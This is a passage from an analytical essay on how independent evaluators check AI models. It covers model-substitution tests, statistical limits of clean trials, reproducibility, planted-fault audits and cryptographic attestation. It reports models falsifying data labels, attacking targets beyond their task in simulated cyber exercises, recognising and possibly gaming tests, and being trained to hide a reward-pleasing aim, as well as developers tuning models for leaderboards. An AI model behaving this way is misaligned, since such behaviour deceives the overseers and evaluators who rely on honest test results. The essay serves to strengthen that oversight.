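Most of the benefit comes from the first few evaluators. Going from five to ten lowers the chance of a miss by less than a quarter of a percentage point and raises the chance of a leak or an accident by almost nine points. If the evaluators shared a common cause of failure, a large group would help even less. A larger group may still be worth having, because a missed catastrophic danger could be far worse than a leak. For CT monitors, the last column is close to zero, so there is little reason to limit their number.

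The figures in the second column also hold only if every finding is disclosed. If a developer could commission five evaluations of a dangerous model and publish only the most favourable, it could present a misleading clean report whenever at least one evaluator missed the danger. With a miss rate of 30%, the chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and hiring more evaluators would increase it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop developers from shopping for favourable evaluators.

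### A few trusted evaluators or many

The risk of leaks and accidents is one argument for relying on a few evaluators whom developers trust with extensive access. They could work inside the company, see how it trained the model and interview the staff. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest, an evaluator could rule out significant deception by the developer. That would require much deeper access, which a company seems unlikely to give to dozens of organisations.

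Goyal and colleagues tested how much access matters. They trained small neural networks to act as evaluators and varied how far into a model each could look, how many queries it could make, and how large the evaluating network was. The results depended on the task:

- To estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access.
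- To detect whether a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input, deeper access was decisive.
- To detect lies by language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit. For kinds of lies that the evaluating network had not met in training, still deeper access did not always help.

The second task is the most relevant to cases where a developer wants to mislead. Ten evaluators who can see only the model's output would all lack the information they needed, even if they shared their findings. Still, the experiment is quite different from real practice. The models in the first two tasks were small classifiers, and the evaluating networks learned from labelled examples, which nobody has for a new model's unknown faults.

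The first task supports the opposite case. For some questions, outsiders with ordinary access and enough queries can do good work, and once a model is on sale they can get that access without the developer's favour. A large group is also more likely to include someone who thinks of a test nobody else has tried. As with certificates, one repeatable demonstration of a problem outweighs any number of searches that found nothing.

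A small group of evaluators is also fragile in a way the table doesn't show. The evaluators depend on the developer for continued access, so they have a reason to avoid offending it, and close daily contact can make them less independent. If only two organisations are qualified to test for a certain danger, a developer that turns one away halves the outside scrutiny.

It seems reasonable to divide the work by how much damage a test could do. Tests that need secret information, or that let a powerful model act with its safeguards off, suit a few organisations with strong security. At least two of these organisations should probably test for each serious risk, using different methods and recording their conclusions before they compare them. Tests that anyone can run safely on a released model can be open to everyone. These tests happen too late to prevent a bad release, but they can reveal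 that the first group missed something, provided that the developer doesn't control who may publish the results.

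## What changes when the thing checked is a model

Outsiders who test a model after its release can catch what the first evaluators missed, but only if both groups tested the same thing. Log monitors don't have this problem, because anyone who downloads certificate 3 gets the same bytes, and two people can confirm this by comparing hashes. A model's weights are also a file with a hash, but they only partly determine how the model behaves. The provider adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), tools such as a web browser, filters against misuse, and settings that control how random the answers are.

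Identity is one of five properties that affect how much a second checker is worth:

| | Logged certificate | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Same bytes for every reader | Depends on version, system prompt, tools, safeguards and settings |
| Repeating a check | Same result every time | Answers vary from run to run |
| Effort needed | All the contents are there to read | Some abilities appear only with the right prompts and tools |
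| Reaction to a check | None | May behave differently if it recognises a test |
| Change over time | None | Any update can change its behaviour |

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. It appeared in second place on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

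The model on LMArena differed from the one people could download. Meta's announcement mentioned this in an easily overlooked phrase about an "experimental chat version". Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first reported second place as Maverick's own result and later added a correction. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

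LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, and it dropped to fifth place when LMArena adjusted the ranking for style. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental" and that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

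The drop from 2nd to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on LMArena had nearly the same score. Even so, more votes could not have corrected the mistake. They would only have measured the experimental version more precisely, however honest and careful the voters were.

Submitting many versions can also distort a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on LMArena's overall ranking, and 43 when it included the ranking for models that handle images. Developers have good reasons to test variants, but publishing only the best score is misleading. If 27 variants were equally good and each score contained an independent random error, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

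### Testing whether two services run the same model

Readers of a CT log can expose a split view by comparing two signed tree heads. Users of a model have nothing so simple to compare, because even one model gives different answers to the same question. They need a statistical test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed one that works roughly like this:

1. The tester picks 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each, both from a trusted copy of the model and from the service under suspicion.
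2. For every two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
3. The tester averages these counts within the trusted sample, within the service's sample, and between the two samples.
4. The distance between the samples is the sum of the two "within" averages minus twice the "between" average.
5. To find out how large a distance chance alone can produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates it.

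Suppose that, on average, 20 positions match within the trusted sample, 22 within the service's sample and 15 between them. The distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If both samples came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as compressed or retrained weights. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Testing each service cost less than a dollar. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. A provider may have compressed the weights or set up the model incorrectly, so the difference doesn't prove fraud.

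A dishonest provider can replace only some of its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when 20% of the answers came from another model, the test raised an alarm only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate for an honest service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a method that ranks each answer from the service among answers from the trusted model. If the service is running the trusted model, every rank should be equally likely. In comparisons among five open models, this method detected full replacement more reliably than a test of the earlier type.

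Both methods can wrongly flag honest providers. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a provider had only added its own system prompt, the first test falsely detected a different model in 67% of cases and the ranking test did so in 53%. The paper's alternative, which had a false-alarm rate of 7%, offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one the model picks. A system prompt changes the wording of answers more than it changes these choices.

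*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with both problems. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A provider's settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the remaining outliers. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7% of the time. With 200 requests, in 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting that another model wrote 10% of the answers. But it had no chance of detecting one older version of the claimed model when the developer's own platform served it with ordinary user settings. It did much better when another company served the same older version, so the substitute's behaviour also depended on who was running it.

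This method needs the claimed model's weights, so nobody outside the developer can use it on a closed model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needs only the developer's official service. It uses obscure factual questions that the official model reliably answers the same way, right or wrong, and that other models often answer differently. The test caught all 155 substitutions in a controlled trial, with no false alarms among 16 honest controls, and flagged 7 of 28 services in the field. A verdict of "same" means only that the service differed from the official model no more than the official model differs from itself. The test also isn't guaranteed to catch a provider that recognises the questions.

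Substitution can affect published research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. Of 24 models tested from three of the resellers, 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers. Some resold models looked less harmful than the official version, and others looked nearly twice as harmful. A researcher who found nothing alarming through a reseller may therefore have tested a different model from the one they intended to test.

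All these tests need something trustworthy to compare with, which an evaluator of an unreleased model usually lacks. Apollo Research tested a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and outsiders can't check how representative it was. An evaluator could save the model's answers from before the release and compare them with the released model's, much as Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting changes in a service over time. But if the developer kept adjusting the model, the test would probably find a difference without showing whether it matters for safety. Hardware attestation, signed evidence that a stated program ran on stated inputs, could identify the model more directly.

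### How much a run of clean trials proves

Even if everyone agrees on which model they are testing, one clean result proves little, because the model may behave differently next time. Suppose it misbehaves with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that n trials are all clean is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n this is approximately

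p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A model that misbehaves once in 100 trials would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. Fang and colleagues use the general form of this bound, which also allows for failures, at 99% confidence. With no failures in n trials, the bound would be about 4.6/n.

By the same formula, an evaluator needs about 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 trials. That may be affordable for short questions but not for agents that work for hours on each task. Even if all 43 runs of Mythos 5 in AISI's July exercise had been clean, the true rate could have been as high as 7%. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce a 1-in-100,000 behaviour about a thousand times a day.

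How to treat a few clean trials depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a hypothesis test and compares the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption, which stands until there is enough evidence against it. If evaluators presume that a model is safe, a weak test with 20 trials will usually leave that presumption in place. If they presume that it misbehaves at least 1% of the time, 20 clean trials are far too few to overturn that presumption, and the developer has a reason to want a larger test.

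### Five evaluators with 300 trials each

If five evaluators each run the same test 300 times on the same version and find nothing, they have in effect run 1,500 trials, and the bound falls from 1% to 0.2%.

If each evaluator instead tested a different situation, the 0.2% is a bound on the average across the five situations. The model could misbehave 1% of the time in one situation and never in the other four, and the average would still be 0.2%. The 1,200 clean trials from the other four situations are no evidence about the one where it misbehaves.

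Small changes in a test can matter this much. Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models and counted how often it falsified data labels. OpenAI published the results:

- In the basic version of the task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%.
- When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, it did so in none of 20,000 runs.

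The second result alone gives an upper bound of 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate in the basic version. Pooling all 30,000 runs gives 0.057%, which is too low for the basic version and too high for the other.

AISI's tests of the same model show an even larger effect. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. An evaluator who ran only the stricter version 100 times would have had about a 67% chance of seeing no such attacks. With the original version, that chance would have been almost zero.

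Unlike two monitors that read the same certificate, evaluators therefore have to choose between repeating a test, which tightens the bound, and varying it, which covers more situations.

### When the test is too weak

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out what the model can do. A model that completes a task has shown that it can, except in cases such as memorised benchmark answers. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it the wrong tools or too little time.

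Scoring can also hide abilities. The testing firm Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers of the form "The best answer is A". After it began accepting them, Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in the same family as Maverick, rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's overall index, The Decoder reported. Maverick gained only one point, so the flaw had also distorted the comparison between the two models. Meta blamed some of the models' other poor results on services that had not yet set them up properly.

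Limited access can have the same effect. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team that could examine the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not. Another team limited to queries might well have agreed with the team that missed it, and both would have been wrong.

Weak elicitation therefore works like the common cause in the earlier example with monitors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the methods everyone uses can't bring out a dangerous ability. If the methods do work, each evaluator still has a 30% chance of missing it, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss it is

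0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.202

or about 20%. Without the shared weakness it would be 0.24%. Running more trials doesn't help either, because 300,000 clean trials with a weak method put a tight bound only on what that method can bring out.

One evaluator might help by working differently, for instance with better tools, specialists in the field, or access to the weights.

### Models that recognise tests

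A certificate's contents stay the same when a monitor downloads it, but a model may respond differently if its input suggests that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They can measure it most easily when the model mentions a possible test in its written reasoning, which they call verbalised awareness.

Developers were already discarding results for this reason in 2025. In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because the model's output often identified them as tests. The scenarios were many variations on three basic stories, so Anthropic suspected that the model also detected the tests when its output didn't mention them.

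Evaluation awareness continued to be a problem in the models of 2026. Anthropic described it in Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized", and reported that Sonnet 5 verbalised it significantly more often than earlier models. Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. Because awareness was high and Apollo had only three days for its tests, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment either way.

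It is not clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real programming tasks from its own staff with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and simulated the responses of outside tools. Astra produced 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. It also showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which might have explained the improvement. But in tasks where neither model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. This is fairly good evidence that Astra's improvement was not only due to noticing the test, although it can't rule out that Astra noticed without mentioning it.

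Awareness of being tested could even make a model look worse than it is. AISI noted that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, its simulated attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real system. But models involved in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated, so AISI did not dismiss the results and began follow-up experiments.

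If awareness does suppress bad behaviour, adding evaluators won't remove the error, because they all test the same model, and it has the same ability to recognise tests each time. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of all trials. Then only 150 of 300 clean trials are informative, and the bound rises from 1% to 2%. If it recognises every trial, there is no bound, even with five evaluators and 1,500 trials.

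Another evaluator would help if its tests were harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary use. One way to do this is to replay real tasks. In OpenAI's replay, an AI judge that had to pick the real continuation chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant that it couldn't tell them apart. Few outside evaluators have many real tasks from inside a company, so the developer may be better placed than they are to run a convincing test of this kind.

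### Findings that go out of date

A certificate's contents stay the same even after it expires or a CA revokes it. If a monitor correctly reports today that entry 3 names example.com, the report will still be correct in ten years. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

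When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on code, its continuations of Wikipedia articles changed enough for their test to detect. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a minor update meant to improve programming will leave the model's other behaviour unchanged.

The product can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and updated its system card on 29 September to cover "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. A finding about an assistant that waits for requests may not hold for an agent that runs all day. The card says its figures for older models may come from later versions than those tested at launch, so two cards can give different figures for what looks like the same model.

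New evidence can change a conclusion even if neither the model nor the product has changed, as when the cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them is no longer met. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated checks would be used to look for smaller changes. The European Union's AI Act has a cruder rule, which Cen and Alur summarise. It requires a new assessment when the provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, so someone has to decide which modifications are substantial.

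Having many evaluators does not keep their findings current when the model is updated. If five organisations approve a model in September and the developer replaces it in October, all five findings are out of date. Repeating one of the tests on the new version would be more useful than commissioning a sixth report on the old one.

### What a single evaluator can establish

As with certificates, a positive finding that other people can reproduce needs only one honest evaluator, even if many others found nothing. But checking the finding takes more work than checking a certificate's signature. Anyone could fake a transcript, so other evaluators have to repeat the test, and the number of runs they need depends on how often the behaviour occurs. For the attacks that AISI saw in 12% of runs, 24 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For the false labels that Apollo saw in 0.17% of runs,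 the same chance requires about 1,760 runs. Evaluators also need access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

An alarm from one of the statistical identity tests also needs to be confirmed by a second test. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, both will wrongly flag an honest service only 0.25% of the time, as long as their errors are independent. They wouldn't be if the tests shared a flaw such as sensitivity to system prompts.

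A useful negative finding has to include details of the testing behind it. For example, an evaluator might report that it ran 3,000 trials on a named version of the model with internet tools and the usual safeguards, that the trials covered 30 situations drawn from ordinary work, that the model mentioned a possible test in 4% of the trials, and that the finding lapses if the developer changes the weights or the tools. Readers could then judge whether a second evaluator should repeat the test or change it. Repeating it would be worthwhile if the first evaluator had run only 43 trials, but if the model had recognised most of the trials as tests, another 3,000 of the same kind would add very little.

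## Technical checks on an evaluator's work

A report of 3,000 trials across 30 situations gives readers a good basis for judging the result if the evaluator really ran those trials and scored them correctly, but readers can't tell this from the published figures. Someone else can examine the evidence, repeat the test, or plant a fault to see whether the evaluator notices it. Special hardware or cryptography can also prove that a stated test ran on a stated model. Each of these checks catches different errors.

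### Having someone else read the evidence

METR did this several times in 2026 for Anthropic's assessments of its own models. An outside evaluator's evidence could go to a second reader in the same way.

One review concerned Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (aims or behaviour the developer did not intend). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed. Anthropic also argues that its precautions, such as monitoring, would probably limit the harm from misalignment that is already known or appears only in certain contexts.

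Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

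The review therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but removed much of its support. This affects how long the conclusion can last, because limited capabilities are reassuring only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 when the review appeared on 20 October.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring without being able to tell.

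Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's document also differed in certainty. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate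 was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Most readers still can't check METR's own judgement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

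A second reader can also find plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which relied partly on an internal survey about how the company used its models. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if the survey had been the only evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR published both the original and updated versions of its review, so readers can see what changed.

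METR could spot the missing answer because the survey data had a gap. If Anthropic had left that person out of the data, METR would probably not have noticed.

### Repeating the test

A second team that runs the test again doesn't have to trust the first team's data. But it needs to know exactly what the first team did:

| What the second team needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | An update can change the model's behaviour |
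| Prompts | In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a clearer rule against internet access cut the rate of attacks from 12% to 0.4% |
| Tools, time and number of attempts | A model may fail only because it lacked a tool or ran out of time |
| Transcripts | They show whether the test software broke or the model recognised the test |
| Grading rules | Two graders may score the same answer differently |

Even two careful teams with all of this will get slightly different results. Suppose one team sees misbehaviour in 10 of 500 trials and another in 16 of 500. If the true rate was the same for both, a difference at least this large would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time, so the difference alone would not justify accusing the first team of anything.

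In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can evaluate the evaluators. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but they could form their own view on difficult scientific questions. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator.

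METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It described its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts or code. Readers can therefore follow the reasoning and disagree with it, but they can't repeat the analysis exactly.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A test about biological weapons may contain information too dangerous to publish, and a developer might train its next model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. Developers also want to protect commercial secrets. An evaluator could still share the full test privately with one other evaluator under the same duty of confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for results, in which the public would get a summary or a redacted version, while company boards and in some cases regulators would see the full report. They also want evaluators to automate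 their procedures and make them reproducible wherever feasible.

A vague finding is hard to repeat even with full access. Cotra considers companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove, and would rather have third parties produce new evidence than check them. This seems right for broad claims such as "the risk is low", but it applies less to a narrow finding, such as the number of times a model attacked an outside target in 500 simulated exercises.

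Two teams can also analyse the same transcripts separately. Anthropic published its analysis of the July 2026 incident at AISI alongside AISI's own. Comparing the analyses can expose a grading error or a strained interpretation, but it doesn't show whether the model would behave the same way in new trials.

Rerunning a test can expose errors even in one's own work. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) rebuilds a system for logging AI decisions because the software released with Beshane's earlier paper did not reproduce the performance that paper reported. For the new measurements, a program recorded a hash of every source file that could affect the results, and the results no longer counted if any of these files changed along the way. An evaluator could do the same with prompts and grading code, and publish the hashes without revealing the files. A second team that later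 received the files could then confirm that they were the ones used.

### Planting a fault for evaluators to find

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) was based on an unredacted version of Anthropic's report about Claude Opus 4.6. METR noted some minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, which made METR think there might be others. But nobody could calculate the assessment's miss rate, because nobody knew how many faults the model had.

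Planted faults get around this problem. The organisers train a model to have a particular fault, keep it secret from the evaluators, and see who finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise of this kind at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*:

1. They wrote documents about fictional flaws in reward models, which are systems that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, for instance, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate.
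2. They trained a language model on these documents, and then trained it to exploit some of the flaws.
3. The model also began to exploit flaws that it had only read about. It seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, even when this made its answers worse for users.
4. They trained the model not to reveal this aim when asked.
5. Four teams who knew nothing about the aim then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes.

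Goyal and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for deeper access because the three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden aim, while the team limited to queries did not. But the training data contained documents that openly described the flaws, which gave anyone who could search it a very strong clue. A flaw that arose naturally might not be described in the training data.

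Results from four teams and one fault are weak evidence of any particular team's ability. Larger sets of test models can provide better evidence. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty. Asking a model about its planted behaviour does not reveal it. An automated investigator found faults more easily in models trained on documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the investigator when it had to decide how to use them. Testing a whole evaluation team is therefore better than testing its tools one by one.

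A score based on only a few planted faults gives an imprecise estimate of how often an evaluator misses them. An evaluator that finds nine out of ten has an estimated miss rate of 10%, but the 95% upper bound is about 39%. The test set should also include models without a planted fault, because otherwise an evaluator that calls every model dangerous would get a perfect score.

Planted faults could also provide the missing evidence on whether evaluators fail independently. Suppose two evaluators examine the same 20 faulty models, and each misses 6. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same model in

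20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8

cases on average. If they both miss the same 5 models, the second evaluator adds little, since it finds only one of the six faults that the first one missed. Li and colleagues could make this comparison for log monitors only by pooling what the monitors found. With planted faults, the organisers know the full list, including faults that every evaluator missed.

Passing such an exercise is weaker evidence that an evaluator would find natural faults. Somebody had to think of each planted fault, so the set leaves out problems that nobody has imagined. A planted fault can usually be described in a sentence, while a natural one may be a vague tendency that appears in rare situations. Evaluators in an exercise also suspect there is something to find, so they may search harder than they would in a routine evaluation. *AuditBench* showed that the method of planting a fault also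 changes how easy it is to find.

Anthropic also seems to give this kind of evidence limited weight. Its Risk Report cites experience with training processes designed to be adversarial as evidence only that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The report also relies on other arguments for its overall claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

A bad result is more informative than a good one, because an evaluator that misses a fairly obvious planted fault probably can't be relied on to find a subtle natural one. To make the test more realistic, a developer could occasionally replace the model in a routine evaluation with a faulty one, much as a domain owner can order an unexpected certificate to test an alert service. The evaluator would have to agree to this in advance without knowing when it would happen.

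### Proving which test ran on which model

None of these checks can stop someone from changing the model or the result after the test. A trusted execution environment can make this harder. It is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the machine's operator can't read or change what runs inside. The processor can also sign evidence of which program it started, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for.

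Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed a system of this kind for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. The design builds on earlier work that ran AI safety benchmarks inside such environments. In a safety test, the prompts would take the place of the application, and the grading rules would replace the agency's scoring criteria. The steps would then be roughly as follows:

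1. The developer publishes a hash of the model, and the evaluator publishes a hash of the prompts and grading program.
2. The secure environment starts and loads all of these. The processor computes a "measurement", which is a hash of the code and configuration it has started with.
3. Someone who wants to check the test sends a fresh random number. The processor signs the measurement together with this number, which prevents anyone from passing off an old signature as a new one.
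4. The checker confirms that the signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer and that the measurement matches the approved model and test.
5. The test runs inside the environment, which signs the result before releasing it. The signed record also contains the time and the hashes of the inputs.
6. The record goes into a log in which later changes are detectable.

If the developer loaded a different model from the one whose hash it published, the measurement would not match. If the evaluator changed a result from 20% to 2% after it had left the environment, the signature would be invalid. The developer doesn't have to hand over the weights, and the evaluator doesn't have to publish the questions.

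The checker still has to trust the manufacturer and the security of its hardware. If all evaluators used the same type of processor, a flaw in it could affect every result. Bicakci also states that attestation shows only that the approved system processed the stated input, not that the assessment is fair or scientifically correct.

Bicakci's design also looks for instructions to the AI that an applicant could hide in white text or in a document's metadata, and it records anything suspicious. This feature would be useful for safety tests in which an AI model grades the transcripts, because the tested model's output could contain similar instructions to the grader. The attestation would still be valid even if that output misled the grader.

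### What a cryptographic proof costs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing secret inputs such as a model's weights or requiring trust in the hardware. The obstacle has been speed. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported that the best methods were thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

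Anthropic and several outside researchers have since built FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in November. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a short value that depends on all its weights. It can then prove that each reply came from that model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the results for Llama 4 Maverick, the downloadable model from the LMArena dispute:

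| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs on one GPU (a processor for AI work) | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds with 24 processor threads |
| Overhead per GPU compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

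No company is likely to accept this overhead for every customer's request, but it may be practical for a test. At 110 tokens per second, one GPU could produce proofs for 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes, after making the commitment. The proofs would take up 5.6 GB, and checking them one after another would take about 85 minutes. Tests of agents would take far more time and storage, since a single run can involve a very large number of tokens.

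An evaluator could save most of the cost by requesting proofs for a random sample of replies after it has received all of them. Suppose the provider used a different model for 10% of the replies and can't produce valid proofs for those. If the evaluator picks 50 replies, the chance that at least one is from the wrong model is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

For a test with 3,000 replies, proving 50 of them would take about 1.2 times as much computing as generating all 3,000 (72 × 50/3,000). This would work only if the provider had to save everything it needed for the proofs before learning which replies the evaluator would choose.

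FlashProve is a prototype with two verifiers. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that one verifier accepts only statements covered by the theorem about the protocol. That verifier is slow, so a faster one written in C++ handles everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all describe exactly the same system. The software is public, so a sceptic can inspect it without relying on Anthropic.

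A valid proof shows that a reply came from the model the provider committed to, but an evaluator also needs to know that customers get this model. The summary of *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes such proofs as a promising way for customers to find out whether they are using the version that third parties evaluated or a modified one to which the findings no longer apply. It also describes this as feasible with current methods. The provider would have to publish the commitment. Otherwise it could give evaluators one commitment and customers another, as a dishonest CT log could show different trees to different readers. The system prompt, tools and filters would need their own commitments.

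### What a log of results can show

A public log could keep these commitments and results in one place and make them hard to change later. Beshane's system shows how such a log might work, although its entries are decisions by a simple program that applies rules to AI requests. The system writes each decision to disk and returns a signed receipt. It then groups the records into Merkle trees and signs each root together with a hash of the previous signed statement. Someone with a receipt can later demand proof that the record is in the log.

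This takes little computing time. An Apple M4 Pro computer built and signed a tree with 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, and verified that a record was included in about 4 microseconds. The slowest part was making sure each record was safely on disk before returning the receipt, which limited the system to about 240 records a second. That is still far more than an evaluator would need if each trial takes several minutes.

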